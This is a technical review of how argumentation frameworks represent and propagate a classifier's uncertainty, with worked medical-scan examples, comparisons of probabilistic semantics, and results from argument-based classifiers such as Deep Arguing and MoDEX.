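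A feature with many possible values can support a class over part of its range and attack it over another. For example, both low and high blood pressure can raise a health risk, so "higher blood pressure" has no single role over the whole range. The builder can split the range into intervals and give each its own argument. Narrow intervals add more arguments to the graph, but wide ones may hide a switch between support and attack. In a forest, the trees' thresholds mark every point where this switch can happen, but a large neural network has no such list.

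A graph can represent interactions between features with an argument for the combination, such as "takes the drug and does not have the condition", or with an edge that starts from several arguments. The number of possible combinations grows quickly, so the builder has to choose which to include. Potyka and colleagues conjecture that a graph with one argument per feature can be both correct and complete only if each feature moves the support for each class in only one direction, whatever the values of the other features. Few accurate classifiers are likely to meet this requirement.

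The exact translation of a neural network avoids the trade-off, because its hidden neurons can act as combined arguments. A network for XOR might have one hidden neuron for "at least one feature is present", which supports the output, and one for "both are present", which attacks it. Each feature supports both neurons. Every edge obeys the rule and the graph leaves nothing out, but a reader has to follow two opposing paths to see how a feature affects the output. Merging the two neurons to make the graph smaller would remove the interaction.

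### What a final strength inherits

These graphs can show where the evidence in a case conflicts, even if they are incomplete. The final strength comes from the classifier, so how well it indicates how much to doubt the label depends on the classifier's calibration.

In the loan network, doubling both weights and the bias doubles every total. The first applicant's total rises from 0.7 to 1.4, and the strength of "will repay" rises from 0.67 to 0.80. No applicant's label changes, because doubling a total doesn't change its sign. The supports and attacks also stay the same, and each graph reproduces its own network perfectly. But if 67% of such applicants repay their loans, the second network and its graph both overstate the probability of repayment. Determining which network is right requires repayment records.

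The supports and attacks in the loan graph also come from one trained set of weights, so the conflict between them does not measure epistemic uncertainty. To see how much the edges depend on the training data, a bank could train several networks, translate each one into a graph and check which edges change size or sign.

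## Attaching a classifier's probabilities to arguments

Suppose a classifier gives a probability of 0.7 that a lung nodule on a scan is malignant, and a separate image-quality check gives a probability of 0.4 that the scan is too blurred to rely on. In an argument graph, the classifier's output is an argument for "malignant", and "the scan is blurred" attacks it. How to combine 0.7 and 0.4 depends on what the numbers mean. Researchers have used a classifier's probability as a base score, as the chance that an argument belongs in the graph, and as a degree of belief in the argument.

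### The number as a base score

If the argument "malignant" has a base score of 0.7 and an attacker of strength 0.4, DF-QuAD gives it a final strength of 0.7 − 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.42. The formula does not require either number to be a probability.

The system for correcting labels on tweets, described earlier, shows how loosely people choose such numbers. In *Improving Out-of-domain Sentiment Polarity Classification using Argumentation*, Carstens and Toni wanted classifiers trained on one kind of text to work on another. Some of their classifiers report a confidence for each text, which became the base score of the predicted label. Support vector machines, which draw a boundary between classes, do not report one, so Carstens and Toni used the F1 score from training, a measure of overall performance. Every text labelled by a given support vector machine therefore gets the same base score, however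 hard it is to classify.

The counterarguments come from a list of 6,815 opinion words, such as "superb" and "worthless", each with a score of 0.4. Carstens and Toni chose the scores that gave the best accuracy on separate test data, and they describe equal scores as a stopgap. The score controls how many words it takes to overturn a label, and does not estimate how often texts with the word "superb" are positive. Under DF-QuAD, one negative word is enough to overturn a "positive" label if the classifier starts at 0.6 for "positive" and 0.4 for "negative", but it takes five if the classifier starts at 0.9 and 0.1. Carstens and Toni used a related formula, so their counts may differ.

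| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy of three classifiers alone | Accuracy with arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets on general topics | Tweets on technology | 53–61% | 63–66% |
| Tweets on technology | Film reviews | 50–51% | 64% |
| Film reviews | Tweets on general topics | 64–68% | 72–73% |

The arguments improved accuracy in every case. But half of the film reviews are positive, so the classifiers in the middle row did no better than chance, and their confidence was useless as a base score. With arguments, all three reached the same accuracy, which suggests that the word list decided most of the labels. The results in the last row are also less impressive than they look, because 67% of those tweets are negative, and a program that always answered "negative" would be as accurate as the classifiers without arguments.

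### The number as the chance that an argument belongs in the graph

The constellations approach treats the graph itself as uncertain. The calculation has four steps:

1. Give every argument a probability of being present. Attacks can have probabilities too.
2. List the possible worlds, which are all the graphs that remain when some of the uncertain parts are missing.
3. Give each world a probability. If the arguments are independent, this is the product of the probabilities that each one is present or absent, as the world requires.
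4. Apply a semantics to each world, and add up the probabilities of the worlds in which it accepts the argument in question.

In the scan example, the argument for "malignant" is present if the classifier's finding is correct. Two uncertain arguments give four worlds.

| World | Probability | Argument for "malignant" |
|---|---|---|
| Finding correct, scan sharp | 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 | Accepted |
| Finding correct, scan blurred | 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 | Rejected |
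| Finding wrong, scan blurred | 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 | Absent |
| Finding wrong, scan sharp | 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 | Absent |

The result is again 0.42, but here it is a true probability. If the two inputs are well calibrated and independent, the argument will survive in 42% of such cases. Blurring the scan doesn't change whether the nodule is malignant, so 0.42 is not the probability that it is malignant, nor is the remaining 0.58 the probability that it is benign.

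In *A Labelling Framework for Probabilistic Argumentation*, Riveret, Baroni and colleagues (2017) distinguish uncertainty about the premises, about which arguments to include and about which arguments to accept. They also add a label for arguments that are absent. The argument for "malignant" then has a distribution over labels (accepted 0.42, rejected 0.28 and absent 0.30) instead of a single 0.42. This is more useful to a doctor because it separates the 0.28, which a new, sharp scan could remove, from the 0.30, which comes from the classifier's own uncertainty.

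An argument can also be undecided with some probability. In an example from Riveret and colleagues, a program runs on a remote machine powered by a solar panel and a battery. The arguments that the program is running and that it is not running attack each other, so both are undecided. If notices arrive that both power sources have failed, they form an argument that defeats "running", and "not running" is accepted. If the probability that both notices arrive is 0.2, "not running" is accepted with probability 0.2 and undecided with probability 0.8. The 0.8 is the probability of having no verdict, not the probability that the program is running. Riveret, Tran and d'Avila Garcez later trained networks on labellings of this kind in *Neural-Symbolic Probabilistic Argumentation Machines* (2020).

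DF-QuAD and the constellations approach both give 0.42 because they agree whenever the graph is a tree that contains only attacks and all the arguments are independent. They give different results once two paths share an argument. Suppose "benign" is the default conclusion, and an irregular edge and a dark core both attack it. Each of these three arguments has a starting number of 1. A fourth argument, "the scan is blurred", has a starting number of 0.4 and attacks both findings. The constellations approach accepts "benign" with probability 0.4, because a blurred scan defeats both findings at once. DF-QuAD reduces each finding to 0.6, then combines them to 0.84 as if each had its own independent blur, which leaves "benign" at 0.16.

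### The number as a degree of belief

In the epistemic approach, every argument is in the graph, and its probability measures how strongly someone believes it is acceptable. Formally, there is a probability distribution over sets of arguments, and the belief in an argument is the total probability of the sets that contain it. The graph restricts which combinations of beliefs are reasonable but doesn't produce the beliefs.

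A common restriction, called coherence, is that the beliefs in an argument and its attacker add up to at most 1. The scan example violates this because 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1. To restore coherence, the doctor can lower the belief in the finding to 0.6, lower the belief in the blur to 0.3, or lower both by a total of 0.1. A milder restriction rules out only cases where both beliefs are above 0.5, so it allows the original numbers.

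| Use of the 0.7 | Result for "malignant" | Is the result a probability? |
|---|---|---|
| Base score | 0.42 | No, unless tests show that it matches observed frequencies |
| Chance of being in the graph | 0.42 if the arguments are independent | Yes, the probability that the argument is present and survives |
| Degree of belief | At most 0.60 if the belief in the blur stays at 0.4 | Yes, but it measures belief and need not match frequencies |

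A class probability is perhaps most naturally read as a belief, since the classifier computed it from the whole image, including the blur. If the classifier saw many blurred scans in training, its score of 0.7 may already reflect the blur, and an attack based on the blur would then count the same doubt twice. A hospital can check this using blurred scans that scored 0.7. If 70% of these nodules turn out to be malignant, the blur is no reason to lower the score further.

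### When nobody knows how the arguments are related

The constellations result of 0.42 assumes independence, but blur might be more common among malignant nodules, for instance because those patients are short of breath and move during the scan. *Abstract Argumentation Frameworks with Marginal Probabilities* (Fazzinga, Flesca and Furfaro, 2022) presents a version of the approach that needs only the separate probability of each argument and attack (the marginals) and assumes nothing about how they are related. Many distributions over the worlds fit the same marginals, so the result is an interval.

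| World | Independent | Lowest result | Highest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding correct, scan sharp | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Finding correct, scan blurred | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Finding wrong, scan blurred | 0.12 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Finding wrong, scan sharp | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0 |

In every column the finding is correct with probability 0.7 and the scan is blurred with probability 0.4. The argument's probability of surviving is lowest if every blurred scan has a correct finding, which leaves 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.30 for the sharp ones. It is highest, at 0.60, if every sharp scan has a correct finding. Every value in between is also possible, including 0.5, so the two marginals don't determine whether the argument is more likely to survive than not.

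In an example from Fazzinga and colleagues, a lawyer expects the other side's witnesses to make two arguments, each with a probability of 0.6. A counterargument to both has a probability of 0.4. If the three arguments are independent, the probability that both of the witnesses' arguments are made without the counterargument is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216, and the lawyer might decide not to prepare for this outcome. Without assuming independence, the probability can be anything from 0 to 0.6. It reaches 0.6 if the witnesses always make both arguments together and the counterargument comes up only when they make neither.

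Finding the ends of the interval is an optimisation problem with one unknown for every possible world. The unknowns must add up to 1 and reproduce all the marginals. With 30 uncertain arguments there are more than a billion worlds, so writing the problem out in full quickly becomes impractical.

For some semantics, Fazzinga and colleagues give formulas for the highest probability that a set of arguments is free of conflict, admissible (free of conflict and able to defend itself), or stable (free of conflict and attacking every argument outside it). These formulas can be computed in time at most quadratic in the number of arguments. But deciding whether the highest probability reaches a given threshold is NP-complete for the grounded extension, and harder still for preferred semantics. Assuming independence replaces the interval with a single number, but computing that number exactly for grounded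 semantics is as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula.

The proof for grounded semantics shows that there is always an extreme distribution that uses at most as many worlds as the number of arguments plus the number of attacks plus two. This makes an interval easier to explain. The lawyer's worst case needs just two worlds, one with both of the witnesses' arguments and one with only the counterargument, and a person can judge whether these are realistic.

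### Uncertainty about the probabilities themselves

So far we have treated the marginal probabilities as exact, but a classifier's 0.7 can be based on a little evidence or a lot. Suppose a hospital has 8 past scans with the same score as this one. Biopsies confirmed the finding in 6 of the 8, and 3 of the 8 were too blurred to rely on. With a uniform prior, these counts give a Beta(7, 3) distribution for the probability of the finding, with mean 0.7, and a Beta(4, 6) distribution for the probability of the blur, with mean 0.4.

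If the two distributions are independent, the argument survives with a mean probability of 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. The variance of a product of two independent quantities X and Y is

var(XY) = var(X) × mean(Y)² + var(Y) × mean(X)² + var(X) × var(Y)

Here X is the probability of a correct finding and Y is the probability of a sharp scan. Their variances are 0.019 and 0.022, so the formula gives a variance of 0.018 and a standard deviation of about 0.13. With ten times the evidence, Beta(70, 30) and Beta(40, 60), the mean is still 0.42 but the standard deviation falls to about 0.04.

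Larger graphs need a systematic method, because the same uncertain probability can enter a calculation several times. Cerutti, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Handling Epistemic and Aleatory Uncertainties in Probabilistic Circuits*, developed one for probabilistic circuits, which lay out a calculation as a network of additions and multiplications. Software turns a set of logical rules into such a circuit. For the scan, the circuit is a single multiplication. The method works from the inputs to the result:

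1. Each input gets a Beta distribution from the data. The method also records how the inputs' uncertainties are related, in a table of covariances. If the probability of "blurred" turns out higher than expected, for example, the probability of "sharp" is lower by the same amount.
2. At an addition, the means add up, and so do all the variances and covariances.
3. At a multiplication, the means multiply, and an approximation gives the new variance and covariances.
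4. If there is evidence, the method divides the probability of the claim and the evidence together by the probability of the evidence, taking into account that the two are related.
5. The final mean and variance determine the Beta distribution for the result.

Cerutti and colleagues illustrate this with a burglar alarm. The probability of a burglary is distributed as Beta(2, 18) and that of an earthquake as Beta(2, 8). Either can set off the alarm, and a neighbour, John, hears it with a probability distributed as Beta(3.5, 1.5). If he hears it, he calls. The mean probability that the alarm goes off is 0.28, so the mean probability that John calls is 0.28 × 0.7 = 0.196. The mean probability of both a burglary and a call is 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07. Given that John has called, the probability of a burglary is 0.07 / 0.196 = 0.36, with a standard deviation of a little over 0.2.

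John's hearing does not affect this result, because it multiplies both the 0.07 and the 0.196 and cancels out. Treating these two numbers as independent would ignore the cancellation, giving a standard deviation of about 0.3 and making the result look less certain than it is.

The researchers tested the method on a standard problem in which friends influence each other's smoking. They chose the true probabilities at random, gave each method only 10, 50 or 100 observations, and repeated this 1,000 times. A good method should make small errors and also predict how large they will be.

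| Method | Actual error, 10 observations | Predicted error, 10 observations | Actual error, 100 observations | Predicted error, 100 observations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking covariances | 0.107 | 0.102 | 0.035 | 0.036 |
| Assuming independence at every step | 0.107 | 0.141 | 0.035 | 0.071 |
| Subjective logic | 0.120 | 0.106 | 0.052 | 0.049 |
| Random sampling, 100 samples | 0.107 | 0.103 | 0.036 | 0.036 |

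Subjective logic is an older system that divides an opinion into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, so Beta(7, 3) becomes 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. It made larger errors than the other methods and slightly underestimated them. Assuming independence at every step did not change the accuracy of the estimates, but with 100 observations the predicted errors were twice as large as the real ones. Random sampling did almost as well as the new method, which tracks covariances, but it took considerably longer and needed more than 200 samples to match the new method's estimates of uncertainty.

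The experiment confirms that the arithmetic is right under favourable conditions. The observations came from the same rules that the methods used to calculate their results, and the basic facts really were independent. A real classifier's mistakes may not follow any rules that the user has written down. The inputs also have to be counts or something equivalent, which an ordinary class probability such as 0.7 does not provide.

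### Beta distributions on a graph of arguments

*Research Note on Uncertain Probabilities and Abstract Argumentation* (Baroni, Cerutti and colleagues, 2022) applies the same calculations to argument graphs. The work was motivated by the language of climate reports, which call a conclusion "likely" and add "medium confidence". The mean of a Beta distribution can represent how likely the conclusion is, and its variance how much confidence the evidence allows. For instance, the paper translates Beta(5, 1.5) as "likely with some confidence".

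They also compare the constellations approach with their own definition, which always keeps the full graph. The probability of each acceptable set of arguments is the product of the probabilities of its members and one minus the probability of every other argument. An argument's probability is the sum of the probabilities of the acceptable sets that contain it.

The choice of definition can greatly change an argument's probability. In the full graph for the scan, "blurred" attacks "malignant" and nothing attacks "blurred". No acceptable set contains "malignant", so its probability is 0 under the new definition. Under the constellations approach, it is 0.42. Baroni and colleagues suggest that their definition could serve as a consistency test. A result of 0 for an argument that started at 0.7 is a sign that the graph and the initial probabilities are inconsistent.

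In the paper's example, arguments a and b attack c, and c attacks the conclusion d. The conclusion has a mean of 0.77 at the start, 0.76 under the constellations approach and 0.58 under the new definition. However, the published constellations results for a and b are wrong. Nothing attacks b, so its mean should stay at 0.89, but the published distribution has a mean of 0.55.

*Supporting Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence via Bayesian Argumentation* (Cerutti, 2022) argues more broadly for combining argumentation with Bayesian statistics. The proposal concerns generative models, which describe how the data of each class arise, whereas most classifiers only learn to separate the classes. Cerutti considers generative Bayesian models promising against adversarial attacks, in which someone alters an input to fool the classifier. Viewing such a model as an argument is meant to add an open assessment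 of its epistemic uncertainty and a way to test it.

A generative model preserves information about how likely a scan is under each class, which an ordinary classifier discards. Suppose malignant and benign nodules are equally common, and a scan like the one being classified is expected in 7 of 1,000 malignant cases and 3 of 1,000 benign ones. The probability of "malignant" is then 0.7. It would also be 0.7 if the figures were 7 and 3 in a million, but then the scan would resemble almost nothing in the model's training data, and a user could take this as an argument against trusting the result. The approach has the usual weaknesses of Bayesian methods, as Cerutti acknowledges.

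### Leaving part of the probability uncommitted

All these methods need a probability for every basic argument, but sometimes there is no information about part of a case. Suppose the classifier's 0.7 is valid only for sharp scans, the probability that the scan is sharp is 0.6, and a blurred scan gives no information about the nodule. If blur is independent of the score, the scan supports "malignant" with 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 and "benign" with 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18. The remaining 0.40 supports neither, so the probability that the nodule is malignant lies between 0.42 and 0.82.

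Straßer and Michajlova (2023), in *Evaluating and selecting arguments in the context of higher order uncertainty*, measure an argument's strength using both the lower and upper limits on the probability of its conclusion. In their example, two conferences will be held partly online if there is a wave of COVID, which has a probability of 0.7. Without a wave, the first will certainly not be online, and the organisers' decision about the second is unknown. The probability of being partly online is therefore exactly 0.7 for the first conference and at least 0.7 for the second. A method that uses only the probability of the premises gives the same strength to the arguments that each conference will be partly online.

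They also warn against accepting every argument whose strength passes a threshold. If a classifier gives three classes probabilities of 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33, then for each class, the claim that it is not the correct one has a probability of about two thirds. A threshold of 0.6 would accept all three claims, although one of the classes must be correct. Dung-style semantics can prevent such contradictions if the attacks between the arguments are defined carefully.

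Dempster-Shafer theory is an established way to calculate with uncommitted probability. It distributes a total mass of 1 over sets of classes instead of only single classes. The scan has a mass of 0.42 on "malignant", 0.18 on "benign" and 0.40 on the set that contains both. Dempster's rule combines two sources by multiplying each mass from one by each mass from the other and assigning the product to the classes that the two sets share. If they share none, the product counts as conflict, and the rule discards it and scales up the remaining masses.

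Suppose a blood test assigns a mass of 0.5 to "benign" and 0.5 to the set of both classes. Multiplying the scan's masses by the blood test's gives 0.21 for "malignant", 0.38 for "benign", 0.20 for the set of both and 0.21 for conflict. Dropping the conflict and scaling the rest to sum to 1 gives 0.27 for "malignant", 0.48 for "benign" and 0.25 for the set of both. These final masses no longer show that about a fifth of the total was conflict between the scan and the blood test.

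Dempster's rule can give absurd results when sources conflict strongly. If one doctor is 99% sure of meningitis, another is 99% sure of concussion, and both give a brain tumour 1%, the rule assigns the tumour a probability of 100%. An argument graph would show that the doctors disagree.

*Composite Argumentation Systems with ML Components* (Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues, 2022) presents c-PABA, a framework that treats trained classifiers as components of a larger argumentation system. It extends probabilistic assumption-based argumentation (PABA), in which arguments consist of rules and assumptions, and some of the assumptions have probabilities. The paper shows that c-PABA can express two existing uses of Dempster-Shafer theory, combining classifiers and merging data from several sources, as simple special cases. A system builder can therefore put the classifiers' outputs and the rules for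 using them in the same framework, although expressing a combination rule this way does not make it more reliable.

Dempster's rule also assumes that its sources are independent, which classifiers trained on the same data are not. Combining the scan's masses with an exact copy of themselves raises the mass on "malignant" from 0.42 to 0.60 and lowers the uncommitted mass from 0.40 to 0.19, though the copy adds no evidence. Combining two classifiers that have learned nearly the same thing would produce a similar unjustified increase in confidence.

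### Marking an argument as possibly absent

If the probabilities are doubtful, it may be better to use an incomplete argumentation framework, which only marks each argument and attack as certain or uncertain. A completion is a graph that keeps all the certain parts and any selection of the uncertain ones, so completions are possible worlds without probabilities. An argument is possibly accepted if it is accepted in some completion, and necessarily accepted if it is accepted in all of them. In the scan example, if the finding is certain to be in the graph and the blur is not, "malignant" is possibly but not necessarily accepted.

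In *Extension-based Semantics for Incomplete Argumentation Frameworks*, Mailly points out that a numerical measure of uncertainty is often unavailable. In a debate, for example, someone may be unsure whether an opponent will use an argument and unable to say how likely it is. The number of completions can double with each uncertain part, so Mailly defines semantics that work directly on the incomplete graph. For almost all the problems he studies, these semantics are no harder to compute than the corresponding ones for an ordinary graph.

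Leaving out the probabilities can also make a problem easier. Fazzinga and colleagues note that checking whether a set of arguments is the grounded extension in at least one completion takes polynomial time, whereas the corresponding problem with marginal probabilities is NP-complete.

Plain marks allow too many completions when arguments share a source. If three arguments rely on the same doubtful rule, they are all present or all absent, which gives two completions, but three separate marks allow eight. Proietti and Yuste-Ginel (2026) prove in *Expressivity Results for Structured Argumentation Frameworks with Uncertain Rules and Premises* that plain marks on arguments cannot represent every such case. Adding dependencies such as "if this argument is present, at least one of those is too" is enough to represent them. The limitation of plain marks matters for graphs built from learned rules,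 where one rule typically contributes to many arguments.

The disadvantage for classifiers is that almost every argument becomes uncertain. Softmax never gives a class a probability of exactly 0, so each class would have an argument that is possibly present, whether its probability is 0.49 or 0.0001. To get a useful graph, someone has to choose a threshold below which an argument counts as absent, so the graph still depends on the probabilities that the framework was meant to avoid.

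### Does independence create false precision?

Most of the precise results above arguably come from the independence assumption, not from the classifier. The scan example supports this. With ten times the evidence, the result was 0.42 with a standard deviation of 0.04, which seems to practically rule out 0.30 and 0.60. But both values remain possible if the relation between blur and malignancy is unknown. More data about blur and malignancy separately reduces the standard deviation but does not narrow the range between 0.30 and 0.60.

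Cerutti and colleagues track covariances, which prevents errors when the same uncertain probability enters a calculation twice. This cannot reveal that blurred scans are more often malignant, so someone has to put that relation into the rules. Such relations are likely in argument graphs, since the trees of a forest learn from overlapping data and arguments often share premises. In Riveret and colleagues' example, the argument that the machine has no power can exist only if both notices do.

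Baroni and colleagues call the independence assumption unrealistic, because some unknown factor can always affect two arguments at once, but they cite experiments on artificial data in which dependencies often made little difference. That is plausible when an attacker is unlikely. If the probability of blur were 0.02 instead of 0.4, the argument for "malignant" would survive with a probability between 0.68 and 0.70, and assuming independence would give 0.686. The possible error is largest when both probabilities are close to one half. If both are exactly 0.5, assuming independence gives 0.25, but the true value could be anything from 0 to 0.5.

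There are better options than assuming independence. One is to model the dependencies between uncertain assumptions explicitly, which Nguyen's *Computing Probabilistic Assumption-Based Argumentation* can do because it uses algorithms for Bayesian networks. Baroni and colleagues propose another, which is to make independence itself open to argument, so that a user who doubts it can attack it.

The simplest option is to count cases in which both facts are known. Suppose the hospital has 98 past scans with the same score. The finding was correct in 69 of them, and 39 of the scans were blurred, which gives the same Beta(70, 30) and Beta(40, 60) as before. If only 34 scans were both correct and sharp, the distribution for the surviving argument is Beta(35, 65). Its mean is 0.35 and its standard deviation is 0.05, so the earlier estimate of 0.42, which assumed independence, was too high.

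## Classifiers that learn their own argument graph

The argument graphs discussed so far describe a classifier, correct its labels or combine its probabilities with other evidence. A graph can also be the classifier. Fidelity is then not a concern, because there is no other model to reproduce, and the arguments that decide a label are the actual reasons for it. The label can still be wrong, so a user needs to know how likely that is.

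### Past cases as arguments

One way to get a graph from data is to reason from past cases, as lawyers do with precedents. Cocarascu, Stylianou and colleagues, in *Data-Empowered Argumentation for Dialectically Explainable Predictions* (2020), build a classifier with two labels, one of which is the default for a case without any information. Each training example is an argument for its own label, and one extra argument, usually without any features, stands for the default. The attacks follow four rules:

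- An example attacks a more general one with a different label, meaning one that has only some of its features.
- If several examples with the same label could make this attack, only those closest to the target do.
- Examples with the same features but different labels attack each other.
- The new case attacks every example that has a feature the new case lacks, because that example is irrelevant to it.

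The classifier returns the default label if the grounded extension contains the default argument, and the other label if it doesn't.

Suppose the default label is "no cast". One past patient had a swollen wrist and needed a cast. Another had a swollen wrist that moved freely and didn't need one. The first example attacks the default, and the second attacks the first as an exception. A new patient has a bruise and a swollen wrist that does not move freely. The new case therefore attacks the second example, so the first defeats the default and the label is "cast". If the wrist moved freely, the label would be "no cast". A doctor can see which past patients determined the label.

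The bruise does not affect this result, although neither past patient had one. The new case attacks examples that have features it lacks, but no rule covers features that only the new case has. A patient with five symptoms absent from the training data would get the same label through the same arguments, so the graph does not show this epistemic uncertainty.

The classifier's output also hides ambiguity. If no two examples have the same features and different labels, the graph has no cycles, and the grounded labelling accepts or rejects every argument. But if two patients had only a swollen wrist and just one needed a cast, their examples attack each other and the default stays undecided. The classifier only checks whether the default is accepted, so it returns "cast". It would do the same if 99 such patients had needed no cast and only one had, because identical examples with the same label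 become a single argument.

Cocarascu and colleagues compared the method with decision trees, which are also easy to inspect.

| Data | Measure | Case-based graph | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms, edible or poisonous | F1 | 0.976 | 0.762 |
| Celebrity photographs, male or female | Accuracy | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Photographs, person or not | Accuracy | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Amazon reviews, positive or negative | F1 | 0.798 | 0.770 |
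| Film reviews, positive or negative | F1 | 0.738 | 0.725 |

The large lead on mushrooms is somewhat suspect, because the decision tree did better with 5,000 training examples (0.826) than with 6,000 (0.762). The small leads on reviews come from the best of many settings, including the choice of default. On the celebrity photographs, the method found nearly every member of one class, but 21% of the photographs it put in that class belonged to the other. Its label for the other class is therefore much more reliable, but the graph for a single photograph does not show this difference.

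### Networks that decide who attacks whom

The case-based method needs features that are either present or absent, and it turns every distinct training example into an argument. Gould and Toni (2026), in *Deep Arguing*, remove both restrictions by letting neural networks set the numbers in a QBAF with weighted edges. The classifier works as follows:

1. A clustering algorithm divides the training examples of each class into five groups, and the example nearest the centre of each group becomes an argument. Two classes give 10 arguments, and ten classes give 50.
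2. One network gives each of these examples a base score.
3. Another network converts every example into a list of numbers, usually 64 or 128 of them. An example counts as more exceptional than another if most of its numbers are higher.
4. More exceptional examples support less exceptional ones with the same label and attack those with a different label.
5. The new case attacks each example to the extent that the example is irrelevant to it.
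6. Each class has a target argument, which represents the average of the chosen examples. The class whose target ends up with the highest final strength is the prediction.

The degree of exceptionality is roughly the share of numbers that are higher minus the share that are lower, or 0 if this is negative. If a new image is higher than an example on 48 of 64 numbers and lower on 16, the degree is (48 − 16) / 64 = 0.5. Irrelevance is 1 minus this degree, so the image attacks the example with a weight of 0.5.

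A minimality constraint keeps the graph readable by weakening edges that skip over an intermediate example. The weight of an edge from example i to example j is the smallest of the following numbers, where e(i, j) is how much more exceptional i is than j:

- e(i, j) itself
- 1 − min(e(i, k), e(k, j)), for every intermediate example k

If e(i, j) is 0.9, e(i, k) is 0.8 and e(k, j) is 0.7, the edge from i to j gets a weight of only 0.3. Only intermediate examples with the attacker's label can lower the weight of an attack, because an example with a different label does not make the attack redundant. Any intermediate example can lower the weight of a support.

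The final strengths come from a semantics taken from neural networks. An argument's strength is its base score plus the weighted strengths of its supporters and minus those of its attackers, with negative totals set to 0. The program repeats this calculation for a fixed number of steps, between 5 and 90 depending on the dataset. If the graph contained a cycle, an argument could indirectly weaken itself, and its strength might swing back and forth instead of settling. Two examples can never attack each other, because at most one of them is the more exceptional. To discourage longer cycles, training adds the penalty

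tr(exp(A ∘ A)) − n

where A is the table of edge weights between the n examples and A ∘ A squares each weight. The penalty adds up all the routes that lead from an argument back to itself, so it is 0 exactly when there are none. This discourages cycles but does not forbid them, which is why the number of steps is fixed.

Every step has a usable gradient, so the program can train the networks end to end. When the label is wrong, training slightly adjusts the base scores and edge weights that caused the error. Further penalties limit the number of strong edges and make the examples more exceptional than the targets.

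### What the strongest class leaves out

To see what happens to uncertainty, suppose a small graph has one ship example and one truck example, each with a base score of 1. Each example supports its own target and attacks the other, in both cases with a weight of 0.5. The targets each have a base score of 0.5, and the new image has a strength of 1.

| New image | Attack on ship example | Attack on truck example | Final strength of "ship" | Final strength of "truck" |
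|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship example much more relevant | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Both partly relevant | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Neither relevant | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Both fully relevant | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The last three images get the same final strengths, but someone who sees the attacks can tell them apart. Irrelevance depends on which numbers are higher, not on how far apart they are, so the third row isn't a reliable sign that the image is unfamiliar. As with the bruise, an excess of something new doesn't count against the examples, so a bizarre image whose numbers are all far above those of every example attacks nothing and belongs in the last row.

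Gould and Toni illustrate the method with a photograph from CIFAR-10 that the classifier labels as a ship. The photograph, as the new case, strongly attacks four of the five truck examples but only one of the five ship examples, a ship photographed from above. These attacks explain the label in terms of particular training images, but not why the network treats those trucks as irrelevant, because the 64 numbers used in the comparison have no names. All the base scores in this graph are 1, so they can't be used to tell which examples matter more.

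The researchers compared the classifier with an ordinary network that had the same feature-extracting layers. The scores are F1 scores averaged over the classes, in per cent.

| Dataset | Deep Arguing | Ordinary network | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 78.8 | 79.0 | 78.1 |
| Bank marketing | 76.8 | 77.4 | 72.3 |
| Chess endgames | 75.9 | 82.4 | 56.5 |
| Covertype (forests) | 67.1 | 67.3 | 54.2 |
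| Glioma (brain tumours) | 82.3 | 81.4 | 82.0 |
| Higgs (particle physics) | 76.7 | 77.9 | 70.4 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 84.0 | 82.7 | – |
| MNIST (digits) | 96.3 | 93.5 | – |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 84.8 | 81.4 | – |

The graph causes little loss of accuracy except on chess, which has 18 classes. Its lead over the ordinary network on digits and clothing is not reliable, because the network's scores varied by about 5 points between runs and the network used training settings chosen for Deep Arguing. Gradual AA-CBR, an earlier system of the same kind, kept every training example as an argument and could not run on five of the six tabular datasets. It scored 34.1 on the sixth, glioma.

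All these scores concern the predicted label. Deep Arguing predicts the strongest class, as an ordinary classifier would, and Gould and Toni report no test of whether the strengths of the top two classes are calibrated. There is reason to doubt that they are. Training uses cross-entropy, which requires class probabilities, and these are usually computed from the strengths with softmax. If all strengths lay between 0 and 1, as the paper's definition says, softmax could never give a class a probability above 0.73 with two classes or 0.23 with ten. But the published formula has no upper limit, so strengths can exceed 1, and the apparent confidence then depends on how large the formula's sums grow.

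### One advocate for each class

Yoon and Kim start from the measurement of uncertainty instead. Their system, MoDEX (mixture of Dirichlet experts), pictures classification as a trial in which each class has one advocate. An advocate's opinion is a Dirichlet distribution over the class probabilities, and the verdict is a weighted mixture of these opinions. For each input, a network outputs three numbers per class:

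- the shared evidence α, which all the advocates accept
- the advocacy τ, which is the extra evidence an advocate claims for its own class
- the plausibility ω, which is the advocate's weight in the mixture, with all the weights adding up to 1

Advocate k's opinion has the parameters α with τₖ added to class k only. With K classes, the second-order distribution is

ω₁ × Dir(α + τ₁e₁) + ω₂ × Dir(α + τ₂e₂) + … + ω_K × Dir(α + τ_K e_K)

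where eₖ is a list with a 1 in position k and 0 elsewhere. Sharing α keeps the output small. A hundred classes need 300 numbers, whereas a hundred unrelated Dirichlet distributions would need 10,000 for their parameters alone.

MoDEX uses debate as a metaphor, but it is not an argumentation framework. It has no attack relation and no semantics for determining which arguments to accept, and its advocates don't respond to each other's evidence. An argument for "ship" lowers the probability of "aeroplane" only because the probabilities must add up to 1.

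In return, the system can measure epistemic uncertainty as the sum of the variances of the class probabilities. This sum splits exactly into the average variance within the advocates' opinions and the variance between their mean opinions. Each invented image below has two possible classes, each with a probability of 0.5, and two equally plausible advocates.

| Image | Shared evidence | Advocacy | Doubt within advocates | Disagreement between them |
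|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong case for each class | 1 and 1 | 8 and 8 | 0.016 | 0.320 |
| Hardly any evidence | 1 and 1 | 0.2 and 0.2 | 0.155 | 0.004 |
| Ample evidence, evenly divided | 50 and 50 | 1 and 1 | 0.005 | 0.000 |

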